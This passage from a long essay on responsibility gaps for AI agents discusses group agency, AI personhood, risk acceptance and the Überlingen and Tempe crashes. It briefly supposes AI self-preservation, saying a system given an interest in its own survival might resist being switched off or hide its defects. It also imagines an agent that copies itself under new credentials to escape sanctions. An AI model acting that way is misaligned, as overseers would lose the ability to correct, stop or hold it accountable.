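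Critics object that it is hard to say what a group is beyond its members. Another objection, which Braham and van Hees trace to a 1948 article by H. D. Lewis, is that blaming a group may spread blame indiscriminately among its members, so that some are blamed for what others did. List and Pettit can reply that the blame belongs to the firm and not to everyone who works there. This reply is harder to maintain once people act on the blame, because people who had no say in the decision may lose their jobs after a fine or a boycott. Blaming only the firm can also protect the few people who did have a say.

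Group agency has a more basic limit in composition failures. The vendor, the integrator and the firm each have a way of making decisions, but they have no shared one. They formed no joint judgement about the lock and could not act on one, so together they are not a group agent that could be to blame. If a loss resulted only from the relations between them, blame would have to be based on what each company did or failed to ask.

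### Giving the machine some form of personhood

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenge the third premise on practical grounds. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties rather than asking whether an AI system is really a person. On their view, a society can split the bundle and give an entity only the rights and duties that solve a particular problem. For example, it could make an AI agent open to sanctions without granting it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

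Leibo and colleagues' main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, nobody may be left to sue. When a ship's owners are out of reach, maritime law lets authorities arrest the ship, and a court can have it sold to pay a claim if the owners do not come forward. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's funds or stop its software. Where there is an owner, they suggest a fund modelled on the Roman *peculium*, money that slave owners set aside for slaves to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

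The limit is a serious drawback for victims. If the planner's fund held $500,000, it would cover only an eighth of the $4 million loss, and the firm or the vendor could try to avoid paying the rest. An agent could also copy itself and continue under new credentials, much as a company's owners can close it and start another to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving agents persistent identities, backed by money that an agent would lose if it misbehaved.

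DeBardeleben doubts that sanctions would work on a machine as they do on a person. Engineers can retrain a model, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career to protect and prison cannot deter it. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Developers could try to give a system a strong interest in its own survival, but it might then resist being switched off or hide its defects. DeBardeleben concludes that the deployer owns the deployment and that the model is a component of it.

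Many specialists worry that treating agents as decision makers would let companies escape responsibility. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as decision makers will fail, and SmarterArticles reports that 72% agreed it will. One of them, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

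Personhood of this kind would not show that a machine deserves blame, even if every practical difficulty were solved. Courts that arrest ships do not think the ships have done wrong. The proposal creates something to sanction when no person or company can be found. It is therefore most useful for ownerless agents, but in the two-copy example the planner's owner, vendor and users are all known.

### Whether a gap would matter

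The philosopher John Danaher questions whether a responsibility gap is always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people sometimes face choices in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Whoever decides has to live with the decision, even if it was the best one available. Delegating such choices to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if they accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

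This does not apply to most composition failures. The firm did not have to sacrifice one copy of its data to save the other, and a lock would have allowed both jobs to finish. Even in the hospital, Danaher's argument would excuse the doctor from blame for choosing between the patients, but not the hospital if careless planning had left it with only one bed.

Königs also thinks that gaps would matter less than people fear, and disputes that they would encourage harmful behaviour. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap nobody need worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Much of this disagreement is about how to define "gap". Königs defines it as an absence of responsibility, whether or not somebody ought to be responsible. He notes that if the definition required that somebody ought to be, his claim would be that gaps do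 not exist at all.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the moral permissibility of autonomous weapons against Sparrow and hold that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about them. It would be odd to prefer a technology that harmed more people because somebody could be blamed for each harm. But if deployers could count on nobody being responsible, they would have less reason to pay for a safeguard such as a lock, and the harms might not stay rare.

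Victims are owed an answer even when no one is to blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as a separate dimension of responsibility. A hospital that lets a machine allocate beds, for example, owes an explanation to a patient who did not get one. Königs distinguishes being to blame from having a moral duty to compensate, so the lack of anyone to blame does not settle whether someone should compensate the victims.

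*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether people could close a responsibility gap by declaring that they take responsibility for a harm. Such a declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain and make amends, as a promise can. But it cannot create blame that nobody deserved before, because it does not change how carefully anyone acted.

### Who deserves blame in the two-copy example

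Neither the operator nor the planner deserves blame. The vendor's engineers would deserve some if they knew that customers ran other maintenance tools on the same data and did not warn them. Whether the integrator deserves blame depends on its contract and on what it told the firm. It joined the tools and was well placed to notice that neither could detect what the other did. If it pointed this out and the firm chose to go ahead, the integrator did what could reasonably be expected.

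The second premise is false of the head of operations, who knew the kind of harm that might occur, had an estimate of its probability, and could have prevented it by requiring the lock. It does not matter that nobody could have predicted the day. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the firm is plausibly a group agent. The argument for a responsibility gap therefore fails in this case, but that does not show that the head of operations or the firm did wrong. Many decisions to accept a foreseeable risk are reasonable. Whether this one was depends on how large the risk was, what removing it would have required, who stood to suffer, and whether the head of operations had the right to accept the risk on their behalf.

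The verdict would change if the firm had never estimated the risk. The head of operations might then be negligent for not asking what else could act on the data. But the head of operations might have had no reason to ask further if a hosting company had managed copy A with its own agent and had given a false but believable assurance that it would never touch the disk without notice. The hosting company would then be to blame if it had been careless about the assurance. If it had also taken due care, the loss would be a blameless accident, and the customers would still be entitled to hear from both companies how it happened.

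## Accepting a risk: what the decision is and who should answer for it

The head of operations accepted a 2% chance each year that the firm would lose $4 million by approving the planner and the maintenance tool to run without a lock. This was the firm's residual risk, the risk that remained after protective measures such as the two health checks.

Accepting a risk is a separate step from estimating it, so an analyst who calculated the 2% did not accept it. Neither did the operator, who knew nothing about it. Writing about robots that keep learning after their release, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that reducing a risk as far as possible does not make it acceptable either. They compare the problem to building a playground, where some children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground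 soft. They consider a residual risk acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. The firm would therefore need a good reason for doing without the lock, and a way to reconsider when circumstances changed.

### Explicit, implicit and delegated acceptance

Explicit acceptance is a recorded decision by someone who knows the risk. In the two-copy example, the head of operations could sign a statement that lists the 2%, the $4 million and the $30,000 and allows the two tools to run without a lock. If the data disappeared, the board would know whom to ask and what that person had known.

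Acceptance is implicit when a system goes live and nobody asks about the risk. For example, the integrator might report that the connection works, and a manager might switch it on without anyone mentioning an overlap. A manager who knows of the danger and lets it continue has accepted it in practice, whatever the paperwork shows. A manager who never thought about the danger has not accepted it in the ordinary sense, but may have to answer for not asking. Implicit acceptance leaves no record of anyone's reasons, which helps people who want to avoid explaining their decisions later.

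A person delegates acceptance by setting a threshold in advance for an AI system to apply at run time. For example, the head of operations might let the planner start any job that it estimates has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the data. Nobody has to approve each job, but small risks can add up. If the planner runs 200 jobs a year, each at that limit, the chance of a loss is about 2% a year (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02). The firm would be carrying its original risk even though every job had met the threshold.

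The estimate may also be wrong. The planner had no information about the operator's command, so it would probably have put the chance of a loss near zero and started the job. The person who chose the threshold accepted the risk, even though the planner applies it. The board can ask that person why the threshold covered single jobs and not the whole year, and what the planner's estimates left out.

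### How established practice assigns the decision

The US military has detailed rules about who may accept a risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under this definition, whether a risk is acceptable depends on that authority's decision, and no level of danger is set. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023.

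Analysts rate each possible accident by its severity and its probability, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. Higher levels go to higher officials. Slides published by NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, quote the 2013 instruction that assigned the levels:

| Risk level | Example from the matrix | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A death, or a loss of at least $10 million, that is likely to occur sometime in the life of the item | Component Acquisition Executive |
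| Serious | A loss of $1 million to $10 million that is likely to occur sometime | An official at the level of Program Executive Officer |
| Medium | A loss of $1 million to $10 million that is unlikely but possible | Program manager |
| Low | A loss under $100,000 that is unlikely but possible | Program manager |

The firm's possible loss of $4 million falls in the $1 million to $10 million range. A risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years. The program manager could accept this risk if analysts described it as "unlikely but possible", but it would go to a more senior official if they described it as "likely to occur sometime". A program can also define the probability levels in numbers, which it must document. The people who rate a risk therefore influence who decides whether to accept it, and a program manager who wants to avoid a senior review has reason to prefer the lower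 rating.

An official must accept the risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For serious and high risks, a user representative at an equivalent level must formally agree. In a test, this representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment in danger. According to NDIA, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, environment and way of operating. Under such a rule, the head of operations could not rely on an old approval after connecting another tool to the data.

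The standard also ranks protective measures. Designers should remove a hazard if they can, then reduce it by changing the design or adding safety features, and then provide warnings. Procedures and training come last, and for severe accidents a program should avoid relying on them alone. Telling operators to check the planner's schedule before replacing a disk would be a weak substitute for a lock.

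US federal agencies have a comparable arrangement for information security. In the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official called the authorizing official decides whether a system may operate, and under what conditions, and takes responsibility for its residual risk. Staff can do most of the preparation, but the official cannot delegate the decision or the signature. This makes it clear whom to ask about a given system, but it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If one official had authorised the planner and another the maintenance tool, each could have signed without considering what the two might do together.

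A safety case gives the reasons behind the decision as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. In the two-copy example, the main claim would be that at least one healthy copy always survives. Two claims would support it, that the planner erases B only after finding A healthy and that the tool replaces A's disk only after finding B healthy. Both are true, but the main claim does not follow from them, and a reviewer who tried to derive it might have noticed the missing lock. A safety case does not determine who accepts the risk. The people who write it often want the system approved, so it helps most when the reader is independent enough to reject it.

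For high-risk AI systems, Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act (on the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges or by what measure, although the Act makes the provider responsible for managing these risks. The order of measures resembles the American one. Providers must first address risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

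The requirement to judge the overall risk is useful because hazards that are acceptable separately can together pose an unacceptable risk. But it covers only one AI system at a time. A vendor could reasonably judge the planner acceptable without knowing that a customer would connect it to disks that a maintenance tool also uses.

### Proposals for AI agents

A company can add software agents much faster than it can add people able to judge their work. To address this, Wang and Liu (2026) propose in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* a responsibility anchor, a person or formal role with the authority to accept or reject the residual risk of a piece of software or one domain within it. In this model, agents can make changes and gather evidence, but only an anchor can accept that risk, so a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor.

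In Wang and Liu's example, an order system uses the label "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that lapse because nobody paid in time. Agents can quickly introduce a separate label, but somebody has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the deadline. If orders and payments have independent anchors, both must accept the change, and it is on hold until they do. If nobody has valid authority over payments, the change does not qualify for a decision.

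That last rule would have stopped the two-copy system from going live if the firm had required an anchor for the safety of the planner and the tool together, but someone would first have had to realise that the combination needed one.

Wang and Liu also distinguish the authority to accept a risk from technical permission. They would find out who has that authority by examining the formal rules, what the software enforces and what people actually do. If these conflict, nobody can validly accept the change until the organisation resolves the conflict. They present the framework as a theory that still needs testing.

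*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) connects acceptance more closely to the evidence for it. Nobody fully understands a complex system, so Dykstra asks what would make a partial understanding accountable and proposes six conditions. The understanding must have a stated scope and assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, and a person assigned to answer for it. It must also make clear what remains unknown, allow people to act on it, and stay up to date as the system changes. Dykstra notes that a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless people have designed the surrounding system to assign that responsibility.

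The firm's 2% estimate, for example, must have been based on an assumed number of disk replacements a year. If the firm later doubled that number, the chance of an overlap would rise to about 4%, but the approval would cover only the original risk. If the firm recorded the assumption with the approval, it would know when to ask for a new decision.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both aircraft from Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a warning system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

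German investigators reconstructed the events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The aircraft were at the same altitude, about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The times are in UTC:

1. At 21:33:24, a warning appeared at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through.
2. At 21:34:42, TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic.
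3. At 21:34:49, the Zurich controller began instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly, and its crew obeyed.
4. At 21:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descended. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
5. At 21:35:03, the controller repeated the instruction to descend. He then turned to another screen, believing that he had solved the problem.
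6. At 21:35:19, the Boeing's crew reported their descent. The controller did not hear them, because another aircraft was calling on a different frequency.
7. At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided.

The investigators found no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. They concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. They also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. So either protection would probably have worked alone, but together they sent both aircraft downwards.

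TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew goes the wrong way, but only under certain conditions. For example, the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and at least four seconds must remain before the predicted collision. The designers included such conditions because frequent reversals would have made crews trust the system less. At Überlingen the conditions were not met, so TCAS did not reverse. This was a form of delegated acceptance, because the designers had decided in advance which dangers would not trigger a reversal.

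The accident was not purely a composition failure, because the controller gave the instruction at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, and the Tupolev's crew flew against a TCAS instruction. Whether the crew broke their rules depends on which passage of their manual one applies. One prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The international rules also left pilots more discretion than the design of TCAS allowed for.

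#### What the managers tolerated

Two controllers worked the night shift in Zurich, but when traffic was light one of them went to rest in a lounge and usually came back in the morning. The custom began when three controllers worked at night, so two stayed on duty while the third rested. The long breaks continued after the company cut the shift to two. Management knew about them and tolerated them for years without writing rules for them or assessing their risks.

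There had been warnings. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft come too close while working a sector alone, and the company afterwards added a distance scale to its radar screens. After two near misses, the Swiss authorities had also questioned the use of single controllers during the day, and the Zurich centre had replied that the practice was common internationally.

On the night of the collision, technicians were working on the control system. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off for some minutes. The visual conflict warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, was also off, and the controller did not know this. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to a nearby airport, so he had to work at two screens with different scales and frequencies, and a fault in the backup telephone system took up more of his time.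 BFU considered the reduced radar system sufficient for safe operation and thought one controller could generally have handled three aircraft. The company unit responsible for assessing risks did not know about the work.

The investigators were not allowed to assign blame. They named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory. They also named systemic causes, including that the TCAS rules were contradictory and that management had tolerated having only one controller work at night.

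In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. According to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*, three managers received suspended 12-month prison sentences for tolerating the single-controller policy, which the court found incompatible with air safety rules. The judges said these managers had known that the repairs would make the controller's work harder. The fourth, a project leader for the maintenance work, was fined 13,500 francs, and DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) also reports a 90-day jail sentence. The Independent reported that the controller who had been resting was among those acquitted. The controller on duty was not on trial, because a man whose wife and two children died in the collision had killed him in 2004.

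The managers blamed the controllers for unprofessional conduct. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the judge rejected the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster. AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*, which cites Reuters, adds that any one of the managers could have prevented the collision by stopping the second controller from taking a break.

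Skyguide attributed the accident mainly to "systemic causes in the interplay between people, technology and procedures". Both that explanation and the verdict can be right, because the staffing practice was part of the system and the managers could have changed it. But the court tried only Skyguide employees, not the people who wrote the contradictory TCAS rules, which the investigators had also listed among the causes.

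By tolerating single-controller nights, the managers had implicitly accepted a risk. After years of quiet nights, they may have believed it was small, but ordinary nights provide little evidence about a night with repairs, a telephone fault and an unexpected arrival. The formal roster also differed from what people did. Under Wang and Liu's rule for such conflicts, nobody could have validly accepted single-controller nights until the company had resolved the difference.

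### Comparing the candidates

Who should answer for accepting a risk depends on several things. A person who could not refuse the risk had no decision to make. Knowing how the components are combined matters because they may look safe separately. Power to change the combination matters because there may be ways to prevent harm other than refusing the risk. It is unfair for one party to take the benefit while others bear the danger. Accepting a risk for oneself is also different from accepting it for people who have not agreed to it.

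For the two-copy example, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Authority to refuse | Knowledge of the combination | Power to change it | Benefit from running it | Consent of the customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (the planner's vendor) | Could decline to sell | Little, unless told | Could build in a lock | Sales | None |
| Integrator | Could decline to connect the tools | Probably the best technical knowledge | Could add a lock if the firm agreed | A fee | None |
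| Approving official (the head of operations) | Yes | Had the firm's estimate | Could require a lock | Mostly indirect, through the firm's savings | None |
| Operator | Could refuse only the command | None | None | Wages | None |
| AI planner | None beyond its rule | None | None | None | None |

#### The designer

The vendor wrote the planner's rule and could have protected every customer by changing it once. The maker of TCAS was in a similar position. Its guide for pilots described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which crews could take to mean that a controller's instructions had priority. After the collision, the BFU recommended that the US aviation authority have the maker clarify the guide.

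But a vendor cannot know every tool customers will connect to its product. If it had to answer for every combination, it would be answering for other people's decisions. It is fairer to expect the vendor to state the conditions its product depends on. If the vendor had warned that nothing else may alter copy A during a rebuild, the integrator would have known what to prevent.

#### The integrator

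There was no combination until the integrator made one, which put it in a good position to notice the danger.

The integrator may have had little authority, though. If it recommended a lock and the firm refused to pay, it could only withdraw, and the firm could hire somebody else. Some combinations have no integrator. The rules for using TCAS alongside air traffic control came from an international body, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines, and none of them was in charge of the whole arrangement.

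#### The approving official

The system ran without a lock because the head of operations, knowing the estimated risk, agreed to it. No other candidate had as much control over that decision.

However, officials often sign documents that others prepared, and they may be unable to check the estimates. A company might give the job to someone too junior to reject a risk, who would then take the blame for a decision that others had made. This is a good reason not to appoint such a person, but whoever really decides should still answer for the decision. If the head of operations could not delay the launch or spend $30,000, the board should question whoever could.

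#### The operator

An operator may be the last person able to prevent harm, and sees conditions that nobody planned for. At Überlingen, the controller could have called his colleague back from the lounge. He first refused to let technicians switch off the telephone lines, but agreed when a colleague asked again a few minutes later.

Operators can refuse a danger only if they can notice it. The controller did not know about the missing visual warning, and the operator in the two-copy example did not know what the planner was about to do. Both can answer for their own instructions, but neither chose the conditions that made those instructions dangerous, such as the staffing at Zurich or the absence of a lock.

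#### The AI planner

The planner fails every test. Its designers could have it reject jobs above some level of risk, but a person would have set that limit. It does not benefit from the maintenance or bear the loss of the data. Its logs are worth keeping because they can help others explain what happened. Wang and Liu leave open the possibility that future laws will give AI systems legal personality, but they assign the acceptance of risk to people and institutions.

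#### Benefit and consent

The firm benefited most from running without a lock, which saved it $30,000 a year. The head of operations may have gained little personally. This is a reason for the firm to answer alongside the head of operations and to pay for the loss. A risk can also benefit more people than it first appears to. At Zurich, the company managed with fewer staff at night, and the controllers got long breaks.

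None of the candidates had the customers' consent. A general warning in a contract that data may be lost would hardly count as consent, because it would not tell customers about the missing lock or the 2%. If the firm had told them, they could have kept their own copies or gone to another firm. Airline passengers could not realistically have agreed to the staffing of a control room in another country. In such cases a representative can speak for the people at risk, as the user representative does under the US standard, but only if that person is independent and able to refuse the risk. Without consent or representation, the head of operations owes an answer to the customers as well as to the board.

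### When authority and knowledge are separate

The head of operations had both authority and knowledge, but they often belong to different parties.

Suppose the integrator had noticed the danger but said nothing, and the head of operations had approved the system without knowing. The integrator should then answer for its silence, and the head of operations for what they asked, or failed to ask, before approving. Ignorance is a good excuse only if reasonable questions would not have revealed the danger. Here, asking "What else can change this data?" would probably have revealed it.

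If the integrator had given a clear warning, the head of operations would have had to defend the decision. But a warning has to reach somebody who can act on it. A sentence deep in a technical manual, or an email to the operator, might show that the integrator knew of the danger without giving the firm a real chance to prevent it.

At Zurich, different people knew different parts of the risk. The technicians knew which functions they were switching off, and the controllers knew that one of them would be resting. The unit responsible for assessing risks did not know that the work was taking place. Managers had the authority to keep both controllers on duty or postpone the work, and according to the court they knew enough to have acted. The court convicted the maintenance project leader as well as the managers, which suggests that neither side could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

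An organisation can bring authority and knowledge together by sending information to the person who decides, for example in a safety case. It can also let people who know about the danger stop the work. The integrator could have had a veto over the launch, or the controller could have had the right to postpone the repairs. Vetoes cause delays, and some will prove unnecessary. If several people must approve, each may assume that the others have checked the combination. It would help if each approver recorded what they had examined and what they had left to others.

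Sometimes nobody has authority over the whole system. If a hosting company's agent managed copy A and the firm's planner managed copy B, each company could refuse only its own part. Wang and Liu's joint acceptance would require both companies to agree before the agents started work. If they could not agree on a lock, each could still keep its own agent away from the data while the other agent was working on it, and each should answer for going ahead without that precaution. On the open internet, where there may be nobody to agree with, an organisation can still choose what to put at risk, and it should have to justify that choice.

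## How people divide blame between the human and the machine

The court in the Überlingen case convicted managers who were not at the controls, but people often blame only whoever was operating the system when it failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for the failure of an automated system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

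### Blaming the nearest person

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

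Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Much of the American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Before the crash, Airbus knew these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

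Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies the combination of autopilot and pilot. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot is still valid by its own standard, so the pilot is the only part left that can have failed. People could reach the same conclusion about any composition failure that involves a person, because the software may have met its specification, while almost any human action can look like a mistake once people know the outcome.

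The operators and pilots did make serious errors, so Elish's argument is about how much of the blame they received. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A few selected cases make this plausible but cannot show how often it happens.

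Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A related term, "liability sink", covers both. Ryan and colleagues take it from a 2024 paper by Lawton and colleagues about clinicians who use AI recommendations. A clinician may follow a bad recommendation or ignore a good one, and in either case may be held responsible or legally liable for the result. The system's developer may face no claim, even though the clinician had no part in producing the recommendation.

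### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

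| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
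| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

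#### The delay before braking

Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had built in a one-second delay, called "action suppression", for emergencies. The delay applied if avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or to increase its braking too abruptly. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

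If the hazard remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limit only when this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, but tests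 by an outside research group also found that a standard car of this model would stop in time or slow considerably.

This conflict resembled the one between the planner and the maintenance tool. Each system could issue a command that was sensible by itself, but nothing coordinated the two systems. Uber avoided the conflict by switching off one system, which also removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, so both systems could run together.

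#### The driver and the company

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers record unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

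The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Herzberg appears in the video from the car's forward camera only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the video suggests. News sites had repeatedly shown that video alongside one of Vasquez looking down, so people were judging her partly on misleading evidence, some of which worked in her favour.

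Uber had made it more likely that a driver would stop paying attention. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events. The company then gave that job to the driver as well, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it had found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails, a well-documented effect called automation complacency.

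The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, so its choice of probable cause is not a finding that Vasquez deserved more blame than Uber, although people who read only the headlines could easily mistake it for one.

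Vasquez broke a clear rule, so the crash was not purely a composition failure. The software reported no faults and followed its braking design, but it could not recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle, the kind of insufficiency that ISO 21448 now covers. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. The head of operations in the two-copy example had the same kind of foresight, which is enough for blame if the precautions were inadequate.

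### Who faced punishment

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver, Vasquez, were possible. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, another Arizona county's attorney. In a March 2019 letter, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019), but she recommended further investigation of Vasquez (Fortune, 2019).

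Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity to test who is liable when such systems cause harm. A civil jury might have divided the fault between the driver and the company, as one later did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

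Elish discussed Tempe as a likely moral crumple zone in an article based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. It was still unclear then whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the test system's tablet. The final report makes her a less sympathetic example, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job and had chosen to watch something else. The verdict on her can be fair while the overall distribution of blame is unfair. Other people had disabled the Volvo's braking, removed the second employee and left the recordings unwatched. These decisions left her attention as almost the only protection, a risk Uber had accepted at least implicitly, and nobody who made them faced criminal punishment.

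The operator in the two-copy example would be a much clearer case. If the firm dismissed the operator for taking the last human action before the loss, it would punish someone who could not have known better and leave the decision about the lock unexamined.

### What experiments on blame can show

Experiments can show whether people judge humans and machines by different standards because they can vary one fact at a time, whereas in a single crash the driver's conduct and the software's differ in too many other ways. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made an error, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made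 errors, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

The researchers warn that this could lead juries to underreact to faulty software. But if software cannot deserve blame, people are right not to blame it, and what matters is whether they blame the company that made it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Niek Beckers and colleagues, 2022) included the manufacturer as a possible target of blame. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

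That result is harder to defend, because most theories of blame excuse people to the extent that they could not have acted otherwise. A participant could reply that the driver chose to use the automation and should have known its limits. This reply is somewhat convincing for a driver who bought the car and read the warnings, but less so for an employee whose company decided how the car would work and how many people would supervise it.

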